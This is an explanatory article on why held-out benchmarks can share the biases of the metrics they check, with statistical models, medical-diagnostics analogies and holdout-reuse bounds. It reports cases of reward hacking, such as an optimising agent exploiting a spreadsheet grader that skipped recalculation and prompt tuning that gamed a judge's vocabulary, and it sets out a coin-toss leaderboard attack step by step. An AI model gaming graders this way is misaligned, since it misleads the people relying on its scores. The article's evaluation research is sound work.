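# Shared bias between held-out benchmarks and the metrics they check, and the limits of blind evaluation

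## Optimisation loops, held-out benchmarks and blind evaluation

Developers improve an AI system by changing it, scoring the result and keeping the changes that score well. A rising score is weak evidence that the system improved, since the developers chose each change for its effect on that score. They therefore set aside a second test, called a held-out benchmark, that plays no part in choosing the changes, and run it afterwards. If the system has not been exposed to the benchmark's questions and still does better on them, it has presumably improved.

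The inference also requires the held-out benchmark to have different errors from the score, a condition that gets less attention. If both reward length instead of correctness, a system that has learned to write long answers will pass, however carefully its developers guarded the questions.

### One loop in several forms

The clearest example of an optimisation loop is a coding agent that works on its own code. Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, a group centred on the University of Cambridge, describe how the agent edits its code, runs a test suite, keeps the new version if more tests pass, and repeats. They report that two such systems, the Darwin and Huxley Gödel Machines, set the open-source state of the art in coding.

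Reinforcement learning from a reward model has the same form. Human raters compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. The reward model is typically a language model that outputs a single number instead of text (*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, 2026). The model being trained then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights of the model that wrote them so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Here the proposals are sampled answers, and "keeping" one means raising its probability a little.

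In best-of-K selection, the model generates K answers to one question, a scorer ranks them, and the user receives the top one. This is a single iteration of the loop with K proposals, and it doesn't change the model's weights.

Agents can also tune the text around a model. *EvoSkill v2* (Huang, Nama and Alzubi, 2026) compares several systems that rewrite an agent's instructions. One of them, SkillOpt, edits a short instruction file and keeps an edit only if it strictly raises the score on a set of validation tasks. In EvoSkill v2's own system, an optimising agent reads the scored attempts and rewrites the instructions. The system keeps every rewrite, because scores are noisy enough that SkillOpt's rule can reject a good edit, but the scores still guide what the agent writes. An agent that tunes a training recipe does much the same when it changes the data or the learning rate, trains a model,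 scores it and decides what to try next. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives one formal definition that covers changes to a model's weights and changes to its prompts, memory and tools. It defines both as updates that the system itself obtains and commits.

Because these methods share a common form, a defect in the score affects all of them. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives the example of a scorer that rewards length without properly checking correctness. Training makes the model wordier, selection keeps the wordier candidates, and prompt tuning adds an instruction to elaborate.

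### Terms, and Goodhart's law

Target quality is the property the developers want, such as correct and useful answers, and no score measures it perfectly. The in-loop metric is the score that training, search or selection optimises. A judge is a person or model that scores or ranks outputs. A judge may supply the in-loop metric, grade the held-out benchmark, or do both.

Blinding means withholding a specific piece of information from a specific party. In the human evaluation for *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), 100 annotators saw two answers to the same question side by side, one from an AI system and one from a real user of a discussion platform. The researchers randomised the order and did not tell the annotators which answer came from the AI. The annotators were therefore blinded to authorship, but they could still see everything in the answers, including length and tone.

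Goodhart's law is the general reason to distrust an in-loop metric. Charles Goodhart formulated it in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, reprinted in 1984 (Goodhart, 1984, *Problems of Monetary Management*). He wrote that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control ...". The popular version, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, came later. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates four mechanisms, the simplest of which can occur without bad intent or any change in the world. If the metric is M = G + noise, where G is the goal, selecting for high M selects partly for high G and partly for high noise, so the winners' true quality is predictably lower than their scores.

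A judge's errors usually follow a pattern that search can exploit, which makes them more harmful than random noise. Wahi gives a constructed example with five possible outputs. The best has a true quality of 0.9 and turns up 16% of the time. The output the scorer rates highest has a true quality of 0.1 and turns up once in 200 draws. Without selection, average true quality is about 0.31. Best-of-K selection keeps the highest-scoring of K draws. As K grows, average true quality first rises to about 0.68, because the scores are right for most of the common outputs, then falls towards 0.10. With a thousand draws, the rare bad output has a more than 99% chance of appearing, and it is selected whenever it appears. If the scorer had overrated every output by the same amount, the ranking would have been correct and selection would have done no harm. The damage depends on which outputs are misscored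 and whether the search can reach them.

*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) draws the same lesson from the earlier literature, that the gap between score and quality widens with optimisation pressure and is a property of the score, whatever the optimiser intends. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports an example. An agent was meant to flag defects such as missing tax clauses, but a wrong label made its correct flags look like false alarms. The tuning loop treated the flags as errors and deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt, which raised agreement with the corrupted judge but made the agent worse at its job.

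### An assistant that learns to write long answers

Suppose a company tunes its customer-service assistant on the verdicts of a model judge that gives higher scores to long, confident answers. Over many rounds the scores climb, while the answers get longer and stop including "I am not sure". To find out whether customers are better off, the company asks a few people to write 500 new questions, which it keeps out of the tuning process. It then pays graders to compare the old and new assistants' answers without telling them which is which. But the writers and graders share the judge's bias, so the writers think of questions that invite a full explanation, and the graders pick the fuller, more confident answer. The new assistant wins comfortably, though customers may be no better off, and someone who should have been told "that depends on your contract" now gets a long, confident answer instead.

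The biases of the judge in this example are common. Verbosity bias, the tendency to prefer a longer answer even when a shorter one is clearer or more accurate, is among the best-known faults of model judges, and *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) also lists a bias towards an authoritative tone. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on wrong answers that were either stated flatly or opened with "I'm not entirely sure". All five significantly preferred the flat version. Adding the hedge to a correct answer instead reduced the models' accuracy in picking it by 22.6% on average.

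Human graders can share the judge's biases. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) varied the assertiveness of outputs and found that human annotators preferred the more assertive ones. Assertiveness also distorted how they marked errors. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) notes that longer answers are over-represented among those that annotators chose in preference datasets. Reward models learn from such datasets, so the judge may share the graders' preferences because it learned them from similar people.

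*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* cites evidence that model judges favour length more than people do, so human graders would share only part of this bias and a human-graded benchmark would expose the rest. Several of the newer reward models that Fein and colleagues tested penalise verbosity instead, apparently because their builders curated the training data against it. Length can also be useful. *JudgmentBench* (2026), which compares ways of grading legal work, notes that edge cases and careful reasoning take space, so its researchers had annotators judge 300 more pairs in which they had reversed which output was longer. In the assistant example, bias means favouring length and confidence beyond what they add to the answer.

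### Three ways for a check to fail

The company's check could also have failed through leakage, a more familiar problem in which the system, or the process that optimises it, has access to the test. Some of the 500 questions might have slipped into the tuning data, and the assistant might have learned those answers. Leakage does harm when the test is a sample meant to represent a larger set of cases. *Where Autonomy Belongs* (2026) measured the effect of leakage on signal-processing tasks by letting program-writing agents read the evaluator's source code, including its fixed test cases. Access could help the agents understand the task, but it could also inflate their gains on the visible cases and lower their performance on new cases with different signals and noise. The same exposure moved the score by less than 1% on a circle-packing problem, where the evaluator scores the one arrangement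 that the task specifies.

The company might instead have kept every question secret but consulted the results too often. It tries forty versions of the assistant, runs each on the same 500 questions, and ships the winner with its winning score. No question has leaked, but the company has used the scores to choose the winner, which is called adaptive reuse. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) simulates the simplest form of the effect, with candidates that all have the same true quality. Choosing and reporting on the same data still produced an apparent gain, which grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of candidates. By that rule, a developer who tries 50 versions sees a little under twice the inflation of one who tries 3. When the researchers scored the chosen candidate on items not used to choose it, the remaining bias was at most 0.4 percentage points. Statisticians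 have good tools for this problem and can say fairly precisely what a fresh or rarely used test guarantees.

Neither leakage nor adaptive reuse occurred in the original version of the example. The questions were new, the company ran them once, and the graders did not know which assistant had written each answer. The check failed because of shared bias: the benchmark rewards the same wrong thing as the judge. Leakage and adaptive reuse concern access to information, so tighter secrecy or a fresh set of questions can fix them. Shared bias comes from what the benchmark measures, and a thousand more secret questions from the same writers and graders would only confirm the mistaken result more precisely. Leakage and adaptive reuse matter here mainly because their remedies are easily mistaken for a remedy for shared bias.

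In Huang and colleagues' system, the optimising agent works on a machine that never receives the validation or test attempts or their scores, an arrangement known as isolation. An earlier version of the system still found a defect in the grader of a spreadsheet benchmark. The grader compared the value stored beside each formula with the expected workbook but did not recalculate the formula, so the agent wrote an instruction to repair the formula text and never recalculate. Any held-out task marked by that grader can be exploited in the same way, so isolation does not protect against the defect. The fix had to be made in the grader, which now recalculates everything.

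Wahi's practical rule is that putting new questions to the same biased judge can reveal memorised cases but will miss a shortcut that works on that judge for any question. A second judge can reveal a shortcut peculiar to the first, even on the same questions. In a production system he describes, a change of prompt raised a judge's pass rate for the agent's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt had adopted vocabulary that the judge favoured. The agent's precision in identifying defects had not changed, and this second measure revealed the shortcut because it did not depend on vocabulary. Two imperfect measures can be useful together, but their errors have to be independent, or at least far from identical. The amount by which a shared error inflates a measured gain can be calculated.

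### Overlap by accident and overlap by construction

The company's writers and graders had no connection with the judge and shared its taste by accident. The connection is closer when the process under test influences how the benchmark is made. Suppose the company had commissioned three sets of questions and kept the one whose results agreed best with the judge, because the other two seemed noisy. Or suppose it had revised the graders' instructions until their verdicts matched the judge's. Neither step leaks any questions, but choosing a benchmark for its agreement with the metric tends to discard the items on which the benchmark was right and the metric wrong, which are the only items that could have exposed the problem.

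Such arrangements are becoming common as models take over building tests. In *MetaBench-Harness* (2026), an automated process evolves new tasks from seed problems, and a model then screens each task for soundness, for whether it measures the intended ability, and for how well its evaluator resists manipulation. The prompt tells this model to act as an "independent external judge", but that instruction cannot make its errors independent of those of the models that wrote the task or will attempt it. In automated research, the errors are even more closely linked when one model family proposes the changes, grades them and builds the test.

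Designers of these systems have begun to separate the job of choosing the test tasks from the job of writing the instructions under test. EvoSkill v2 lets an agent turn a user's description of a benchmark into a fixed task list, and Huang and colleagues insist that this agent must not also write the instructions, since it could then raise a low score by changing which examples count. They also leave the grader to the user. Iacob and colleagues instead let the search produce new evaluators while it runs. A new evaluator replaces the old one only if, on a cautious estimate, it does better on a fixed set of real examples with known answers. This keeps the evaluators from drifting, but the group acknowledges that it also limits the evaluation to what the fixed examples can already measure.

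## How an unseen benchmark can share the metric's errors

The customer-service benchmark was isolated from the tuning process but shared the judge's bias. A held-out benchmark must be isolated from tuning, and its errors must be independent of those of the metric it checks. A developer can meet either requirement without meeting the other.

### Isolation and independent errors

Isolation means the process that proposes and selects changes has no access to the benchmark's items, answers or scores. Developers can check most of this by inspecting file permissions, logs and training data.

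The benchmark H is independent of the in-loop metric M, in the sense used here, if their errors are independent. With both measures on the same scale as target quality Q, each measure's error on an answer is its score minus the answer's true quality, so E_M = M − Q and E_H = H − Q. The errors are independent if, across the answers the search could produce, knowing E_M doesn't change the probabilities for E_H. This means P(E_H ≤ t | E_M = e) = P(E_H ≤ t) for every t and e. Under shared bias this condition fails, and the two measures tend to overrate the same answers.

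The definition refers to errors rather than scores because two accurate measures both follow quality, so they will rank answers similarly even if their mistakes have nothing in common. It also refers to a particular set of answers because two graders might err independently on ordinary answers but share errors on the long, confident ones that training produces.

An error that raises every score equally does not affect selection, even if the benchmark and the metric share it. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) therefore separates these constant offsets from errors that vary between answers to the same question.

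Difficulty can also make errors look dependent when they are not, since two students who have never met will both tend to miss the hardest question in an exam. Kuai, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias*, allow for this when they compare the wrong answers of language models. They call two models independent if, among tasks of equal difficulty, one model's failure does not help predict the other's, and they estimate difficulty from the share of the remaining models that fail. But if nearly every model makes the same mistake, this method rates the task as hard and attributes the shared mistake to difficulty rather than dependence.

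A benchmark can be isolated, independent of the metric, both, or neither. In the hypothetical cases below, a company tunes an assistant using a model judge that favours long answers.

| | Errors independent of the judge's | Errors shared with the judge |
|---|---|---|
| **Isolated** | The company counts how many customers come back with the same problem, and the tuning process never receives the counts. | Graders who also like long answers mark 500 secret questions. |
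| **Not isolated** | An arithmetic test with an exact answer key has leaked into the training data. | The judge itself grades questions that also appear in the tuning set. |

The leaked arithmetic test will overstate the assistant's ability, because the assistant may have memorised the answers. But the answer key marks answers regardless of length, so the judge's length bias doesn't add to the inflation, and new arithmetic questions would fix the test. The customer counts come closest to a sound check, though even they may not be independent, because a confident wrong answer might persuade some customers to stop asking.

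### A model with two measures

A small model shows how much a shared error can inflate a result. Suppose that the quality of the candidates has mean 0 and variance 1, so that gains are in standard deviations of quality above the average candidate. The metric and the benchmark each add an error:

M = Q + E_M and H = Q + E_H.

Both errors have mean 0 and variance s², their correlation is r, and they are independent of Q. All the variables are jointly Gaussian. A larger s² means worse measures, and a larger r means they share more of their error.

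For Gaussian variables with mean 0, the average of Y among cases where X = x is x · Cov(Y, X)/Var(X). Here Var(M) = 1 + s². Quality is unrelated to the errors, so Cov(Q, M) = 1, while Cov(H, M) = 1 + rs², because the two errors have covariance rs². Writing E[ ] for an average, this gives

E[Q | M = m] = m/(1 + s²)

E[H | M = m] = m(1 + rs²)/(1 + s²).

Dividing the true gain by the benchmark's gain leaves 1/(1 + rs²), which is the share of the benchmark's gain that is real.

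These formulas assume that the search picks the candidate with the highest M and never uses H, so any inflation in H comes entirely from the correlation between the errors in M and H.

When s² = 1, the metric score M has a standard deviation of √2. The largest of 100 standard Gaussian draws averages about 2.51, so the highest metric score among 100 candidates averages about 3.55. The true quality of the candidate with that score averages half as much.

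| s² | r | Gain on the metric | Gain on the benchmark | True gain | Metric minus benchmark | Real share of the benchmark's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 3.55 | 2.66 | 1.77 | 0.89 | 67% |
| 1 | 1 | 3.55 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 0 | 50% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 5.61 | 3.36 | 1.12 | 2.24 | 33% |

When r is positive, one can split each error into a part shared by both measures, with variance rs², and a part specific to one of them. Selecting for a high M raises each part of M in proportion to its variance. With s² = 1 and r = 0.5, the winner's M of 3.55 consists of 1.77 of quality, 0.89 of shared error and 0.89 of error specific to the metric. The winner's benchmark score is 2.66 because it includes the quality and the shared error but not the metric's specific error.

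Developers often treat the gap between the metric and the benchmark as a sign of over-optimisation. In the model, that gap equals the metric's true overstatement multiplied by 1 − r. The metric overstates the winner's quality by 1.77 in each of the first three rows of the table, yet the gap falls from 1.77 to 0.89 and then to zero as r rises. A small gap could mean that the metric is accurate or that the benchmark has the same errors.

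The benchmark can also mislead when it shows a much smaller gain than the metric. In the row with s² = 4, it cuts the claimed gain from 5.61 to 3.36, but only a third of the remaining gain is real. Although the correlation is still 0.5, the measures are less accurate, and the inflation depends on the covariance of the two errors, rs². A weak correlation can therefore matter if the measures are poor enough. With s² = 4 and r = 0.1, nearly 30% of the benchmark's gain is false.

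The correlation can also be negative. Fein and colleagues found that some newer reward models penalise long answers. If such a model is the metric, a benchmark whose graders prefer long answers would err in the opposite direction. With s² = 1 and r = −0.5, the benchmark would show a gain of 0.89 when the true gain was 1.77. Opposite errors are better than shared ones for avoiding false claims of progress, but they can lead a developer to discard a real improvement.

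#### More questions and more candidates

A larger benchmark reduces noise but not the shared error. Suppose that, in the row with s² = 4, each test question adds independent random noise with a standard deviation of 5. With ten questions, the benchmark's average result has a standard error of about 1.6, and a typical 95% interval around 3.36 runs from roughly 0.3 to 6.5. This interval is almost useless because it is so wide, but it includes the true gain of 1.12. With 10,000 questions, the interval narrows to about 3.26 to 3.46 and no longer includes the true gain.

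Searching more candidates increases the false part of the benchmark's gain. With s² = 1 and r = 0.5, going from 100 candidates to 10,000 raises the true gain from 1.77 to 2.72 and the benchmark's gain from 2.66 to 4.09. The true gain stays at two thirds of the benchmark's gain, but the difference between them grows from 0.89 to 1.36.

Afrin and Shihab prove a limit on this growth that holds when the errors' tails are no heavier than a Gaussian's. If v is the variance parameter of the judge's error and K the number of candidates, the average overstatement of the chosen answer, apart from any constant offset, is at most √(2v log K). They tested the limit in 120 simulated settings with 50,000 prompts each, drawing quality and errors from the same kind of Gaussian model as above. The overstatement never exceeded 0.557 of the limit. The formula for E[Q | M = m] gives nearly the same figure, 0.556,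 for a single judge and 32 candidates, the largest search they simulated. The simulation confirms the arithmetic but does not test whether real judges behave this way.

### What the model leaves out

The model gives the developer a better result than the customer-service example did. The true gain is always positive, however bad the measures are, so the benchmark can exaggerate progress but cannot show progress where there is none. This follows from the assumption that the errors are unrelated to quality, which can fail with real judges. If the best answer to many questions is "that depends on your contract", and the judge marks down hedging, its errors are most negative on the best answers. The general formula for the true gain is m · Cov(Q, M)/Var(M), where Cov(Q, M) = 1 + Cov(Q, E_M). When Cov(Q, E_M) is −1, selecting on the metric does not improve the answers, and when it is below −1,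 selection makes them worse. A benchmark that also marks down hedging could still show an improvement.

The Gaussian assumption matters because a search selects extremes, while a correlation describes the whole pool. Suppose the two measures' errors are independent on 999 answers in 1,000, with s² = 1, but both measures overrate the remaining answer by five standard deviations. The correlation between the errors is then only about 0.02, and the formula implies that 98% of the benchmark's gain is real. But a search through 10,000 candidates will encounter about ten of these overrated answers and will usually choose one of them. The benchmark then shows a gain of about 6.5, of which about 1.5 is real. Afrin and Shihab warn more generally that heavy-tailed errors can make an estimate based on covariance "severely optimistic", even when the covariance itself is accurate.

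The analysis also assumes that every candidate comes from a fixed pool, which suits best-of-K selection. In training, the pool moves towards whatever the metric rewards, and s² and r can change with it. Errors measured on the original model's answers may therefore be a poor guide to errors on the trained model's answers. Afrin and Shihab extend their limit to searches that react to earlier scores, provided the errors stay within the same bounds given the search's full history so far. They do not claim that this condition holds when a model trains against its judges.

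So the figures in the table are best read as an illustration of size and direction. Applying the formula to a real benchmark requires rs², which the scores do not provide.

### Why scores alone cannot reveal shared bias

A developer with both scores for every candidate might hope to estimate the shared error and subtract it. Unlimited data would not make this possible. Take any function h of the answer, such as a bonus for length. Add it to quality and subtract it from both errors:

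Q′ = Q + h, E_M′ = E_M − h, E_H′ = E_H − h.

The metric's score is now Q′ + E_M′, which equals Q + E_M, and the benchmark's score is also unchanged. Every average, correlation and gap computed from the scores therefore stays the same. But the two descriptions differ in which answers are good and how much bias the measures share.

With s² = 1 and r = 0.5, each measure has a variance of 2, and their covariance is 1.5. The variances and covariance are the same if h, the common part of the error, is counted as quality, so that quality has a variance of 1.5 and the remaining errors are independent with a variance of 0.5. In both cases, the best of 100 candidates scores 3.55 on the metric and 2.66 on the benchmark, but the true gain is 1.77 if h is error and 2.66 if h is quality. If h is a preference for length, the question is whether longer answers serve customers better, and no amount of scoring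 by people and models that prefer length can answer it.

In an analysis of panels, Afrin and Shihab prove the result for any number of judges. They require h to average zero over the candidates, so that the errors still average zero. A held-out benchmark counts as one more judge in their proof, because keeping it away from the optimiser does not change the algebra. They also show that h does not affect disagreement among the judges. If a metric and a benchmark disagree, at least one of them must be wrong, but they can agree while sharing any amount of error.

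The same algebra applies to any two thermometers, and people can still discover that thermometers are wrong by using something besides the readings, such as the knowledge that ice melts at a fixed temperature. Afrin and Shihab allow for finding a metric's errors in the same way, with an outside measure of quality or a justified assumption about the structure of the errors. In the customer-service case, somebody could look up the contract. The argument limits what scores can establish, so it affects only developers who compare nothing but scores.

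Afrin and Shihab compared two held-out reward models from different model families. On school mathematics problems, which had exact answers, the models' rank correlation was 0.42. When at least one candidate was correct, the two models ranked a correct answer first 73% and 66% of the time. On open-ended prompts, which had no answer key, their correlation was −0.21, so the scores showed that the models conflicted but gave no reason to trust either. In a separate pilot, Afrin and Shihab trained a small model on preferences from several judges and evaluated it with a held-out judge. They warn that a held-out reward model can share errors with the training judges, so it is an incomplete test.

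Kuai and colleagues tested 18 language models from six families on questions with verifiable answers and found statistically significant dependence among their failures. They then examined whether a model tends to approve wrong answers from models whose failures resemble its own. Without an answer key, such approvals would look like confirmation that the answers were right. On a separate set of multiple-choice questions, this over-endorsement correlated with dependence at about 0.51 or 0.52, depending on which of their two measures of dependence they used. On mathematics problems, the correlation was 0.44 or 0.46. These correlations do not prove that dependence caused the bad judgements, but they are what we would expect if judges overlook errors they would have made themselves.

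### The same problem in medical testing

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they evaluate a new diagnostic test. They compare it with a reference standard, the best existing test, which is often imperfect too. The new test corresponds to the in-loop metric, the reference standard to the held-out benchmark, and the patient's true condition to target quality. Researchers judge a test by its sensitivity, the share of sick people it detects, and its specificity, the share of healthy people it clears.

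*A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* (Storey, Huang and colleagues, 2015) works through a hypothetical example. Blood culture, the usual reference for typhoid, detects about half of the true cases and, in the example, never gives a false alarm. A new test has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. Of 1,000 patients, 200 have typhoid; culture finds 100 of them, and the new test finds 160.

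If the two tests miss patients independently, the new test detects 80 of the 100 cases that culture found, so its apparent sensitivity is 80%, which is correct. If the tests' results instead have a correlation of 0.4 among the sick, perhaps because both respond to the more severe infections, the new test still finds 160 cases, but 96 of them are among the 100 that culture found and only 64 are among those culture missed. The researchers can see only the first group, so they report a sensitivity of 96%.

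Measured against culture, the new test appears to have a specificity of 82.2% when the errors are independent and 84.0% when they are correlated. Both figures are below the true 90% because the comparison counts the new test's correct detections of patients whom culture missed as false alarms. A shared error thus raises both apparent sensitivity and apparent specificity in this example, but it does not raise both above their true values.

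Storey and colleagues also found an average sensitivity of 96% for PCR tests, which detect the bacterium's genetic material, when they pooled 16 real comparisons with blood culture. PCR may really be that sensitive, but the constructed example shows that a test with a sensitivity of 80% could produce the same figure. Storey and colleagues acknowledge that the imperfect reference biases their pooled results. They think typhoid tests in general are unlikely to be fully independent, because the tests tend to detect related biological markers.

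Medical reviewers already treat blinding and accuracy as separate requirements. Storey and colleagues graded studies using a checklist with one item on whether staff read each test without knowing the other's result, and another on whether the reference test was likely to classify patients correctly. Even if staff read both typhoid tests blind, the correlation of 0.4 would remain, because it comes from the infections and the tests.

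#### When independent errors make a system look worse

*Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* (Foody, 2023) simulated a classifier that is 80% accurate and checked it against reference labels that are 90% correct. If the errors are independent, the classifier appears to be 74% accurate, because many of the reference's errors count against the classifier. If every reference error falls on a case the classifier also gets wrong, the two agree on those cases and the apparent accuracy rises to 90%.

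With only two possible labels, the classifier and the reference always agree when both are wrong. In Foody's example, the apparent accuracy is therefore 70% plus twice the share of cases that both get wrong. If half of the reference's mistakes coincide with the classifier's, the apparent accuracy is exactly 80%, and the two distortions cancel. The apparent accuracy is too low if the overlap is smaller and too high if it is larger.

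In the Gaussian model, independent errors left the measured gain unbiased because they were as likely to raise a score as to lower it, so they averaged out. But when the measure is agreement between labels, mistakes in the reference labels mostly lower a good classifier's score. A developer could therefore see 74% on a benchmark with independent errors and 90% on one that shares the classifier's mistakes, and might take the higher figure as the better evidence. Choosing a benchmark on that basis would favor those that share the classifier's mistakes.

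Foody also tested a classifier that was no better than a coin toss against a reference that was 70% correct and shared the classifier's mistakes. The classifier's Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification, reached 0.65.

#### Corrections and their assumptions

Researchers can try to correct for an imperfect reference standard if they know its error rates. In *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021) compared two methods for doing this in simulations. When the errors of the new test and the reference were independent, one method recovered the new test's true sensitivity and specificity well, except where the disease was very rare or very common. When the errors were correlated, both methods failed unless the correlation was close to zero. In one case where they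 failed, the new test had a sensitivity and specificity of 80%, the reference had 90% for both, and the correlation was roughly 0.4.

The choice of correction can matter as much as the data. In a clinical data set that Umemneku Chikere and colleagues reanalysed, a cytology test had a raw sensitivity of 65% against biopsy. One correction raised it to 89% and the other lowered it to 50%, though both assumed independent errors. This implies that an average error rate isn't enough for AI evaluation. A developer who knows that a benchmark's graders are right 90% of the time still doesn't know whether the judge also gets the other 10% wrong.

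Adding more tests helps less than one might expect. Researchers without a perfect reference can give several tests to the same patients and fit a latent class model, a statistical model that infers each patient's unknown true condition from the pattern of results. The simplest version assumes that the tests err independently, and researchers often look for pairs that don't by measuring how well the model fits. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* (Okkaoglu, Welton and Jones, 2024) examined these measures of fit on about half a million simulated data sets. Each contained four tests, and the first two had correlated results among the sick.

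The measures found the correlated pair only 10% to 12% of the time. They wrongly flagged the third and fourth tests, which were independent, in 50% to 65% of cases. This probably happened because the model treated agreement between the first two tests as evidence of the truth, which made the other two appear to err together. The model also tended to overestimate the sensitivity of the correlated tests. The measures were better at detecting that there was a problem, which they did in 65% to 74% of cases, but a researcher who used them to locate it would usually have corrected the wrong pair.

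More elaborate models allow for correlated errors, but the data may not be enough to choose between them. *Latent Class Analysis*, a paper on diagnosing schistosomiasis, reviews simulations in which different models of the correlation gave substantially different estimates of sensitivity, specificity and prevalence. With ten or fewer diagnostic tests, two forms of correlation were typically very difficult to tell apart statistically.

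Researchers therefore often decide which errors to treat as shared by considering how the tests work. *Application of Bayesian modeling for diagnostic assays of Mycobacterium avium subsp. paratuberculosis* combines two immunoassays, a PCR test and a culture for a bacterial infection in sheep and goats. Its model allows the immunoassays' errors to be correlated, because both measure the same biological process, but treats them as independent of the PCR and culture errors. It also allows PCR and culture errors to be correlated, though some other studies assume they are independent.

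## What keeping a benchmark hidden guarantees

Developers can seldom show that a benchmark's errors are independent of the metric's, but they can usually keep the benchmark hidden, and statisticians can say exactly what that achieves. Suppose a developer draws n questions at random from a large pool and runs a finished system on them once. Write A_S for the system's accuracy on this sample S, and A_D for the accuracy it would have on the whole pool D, which is also its expected score on the test. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that the two differ by more than a margin ε:

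P(|A_S − A_D| > ε) ≤ 2 exp(−2ε²n).

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 and solving for the margin gives ε = √(ln(2/0.05)/(2n)). For n = 1,000 this is 0.043, so with 95% confidence the measured accuracy lies within 4.3 percentage points of its expected value. The inequality holds for any system and for questions of any difficulty, provided the developer draws the questions independently and finalizes the system without using any information about the sample. Isolating the benchmark ensures the second condition.

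*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) gives the bound for several systems. If a developer fixes k systems in advance and tests them all on the same n questions, the probability that at least one score is off by more than ε is at most 2k exp(−2ε²n), the sum of the bounds for the individual systems. For 1,000 systems and 1,000 questions, a margin of 7.3 points covers all the scores at once with 95% probability. For a million systems, the margin is only 9.4 points, because it depends on k only through its logarithm.

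Real benchmarks are often much smaller. Huang and colleagues tested their evolved instructions on 104 held-out spreadsheet tasks, with three attempts at each, and the pass rate rose from 26% to 40%. By Hoeffding's inequality, each figure has a margin of error of 13 points. Comparing the two on the same tasks is more precise because differences in difficulty largely cancel, but some tasks share a reference workbook, so they are not fully independent.

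The hidden tasks were still useful, because only a hidden set could show that much of the apparent progress was specific to the training tasks. After two rounds of rewriting, the agent passed 36 of the 57 training tasks on all three attempts, up from 10. On the 57 validation tasks, which the optimising agent never saw, that number rose only from 5 to 10.

### Why repeated use breaks the bound

The bound for k systems assumes that the developer wrote the list before seeing any score. Under adaptive reuse, each new system depends on earlier scores, which depend on the particular questions in the sample. A valid list would have to include every system the developer might have built after any possible sequence of scores. A test with 1,000 questions has 1,001 possible scores, so ten submissions have about 10³⁰ possible outcomes. With that number as k, the bound still holds, but its margin for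 the eleventh system is 19 points, which is too wide to be very informative.

Blum and Hardt describe a simple attack that exploits this. The attacker needs no knowledge of the subject and doesn't even read the questions:

1. Fill in k answer sheets for a test of yes/no questions by tossing a coin for every answer.
2. Submit them all and note the scores.
3. Discard every sheet that scored below 50%.
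4. For each question, submit the answer that most of the remaining sheets gave.

With 1,000 questions, the random scores have a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, so the surviving sheets average a little over 51%. Each is slightly more likely to be right than wrong on any given question, and a majority vote among many such sheets amplifies this advantage. After 1,000 random sheets, the combined sheet would score about 71% by a normal approximation, but it would score 50% on new questions. This 21-point error is about three times the margin for 1,000 systems fixed in advance.

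Blum and Hardt prove that the inflation from this attack grows at least in proportion to √(k/n). They also simulated it under the rules of Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions. Kaggle shows participants their scores for part of the test on a public leaderboard and uses the rest of the test to decide the winner. The simulated competition had 12,000 answers, 4,000 of which were used for the public score. The attack strongly inflated that score, but the combined sheet scored at chance on the other 8,000 answers.

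Even honest analysts can overfit to held-out data. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 held-out examples and 10,000 candidate variables. The labels were random, so no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. The analyst kept variables whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets and was large enough in each, then built a classifier from the 500 most strongly correlated. Its accuracy on the same held-out examples was over 63%. The final test was not independent because the analyst had already used those examples to check each variable, which looks like good practice.

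### Rationing what the scores reveal

Both remedies from 2015 put a program between the analyst and the hidden data and limit what its answers reveal. Dwork and colleagues call theirs Thresholdout. It works as follows:

1. The analyst submits a system, and the program computes its accuracy on the training set and on the holdout.
2. The program compares the gap between the two with a threshold, such as 4 points, to which it has added random noise.
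3. If the gap is below the noisy threshold, the program returns the training accuracy, which the analyst could already calculate.
4. If the gap is above it, the program returns the holdout accuracy with fresh noise, deducts one unit from a fixed budget and redraws part of the noise in the threshold.
5. Once the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

The analyst therefore learns from most answers only that the training score was about right. The noise ensures that no single held-out example has much effect on any answer, so the analyst cannot gradually fit the system to those examples. The number of systems that Thresholdout can check grows exponentially with the size of the holdout, as long as the number that overfit the training set grows more slowly than the square of that size. *The Generic Holdout* (2018), which proposes an alternative, identifies this cap on overfitted systems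 as a limitation of Thresholdout.

In the simulation with random labels, Thresholdout stopped the analyst from overfitting the holdout, although the accuracy it reported could be off by up to 4 points. Dwork and colleagues used looser settings there than their proof requires, and they say the proof's values are not meant for direct application. Their formula would require about 1.7 million held-out examples to guarantee 1,000 answers to within 10 points with 95% confidence, even with a budget of one. The method is therefore a sensible precaution for a benchmark of ordinary size, but it doesn't provide a usable formal guarantee.

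Blum and Hardt's Ladder addresses the narrower problem of keeping a leaderboard accurate. It stores each participant's best score so far. When a new submission beats that score by more than a set margin, the Ladder publishes the new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of the margin. Otherwise it publishes the old score again. With a margin of 1 point and a best score of 80%, it returns 80% for a submission that scores 80.6% and 82% for one that scores 81.7%.

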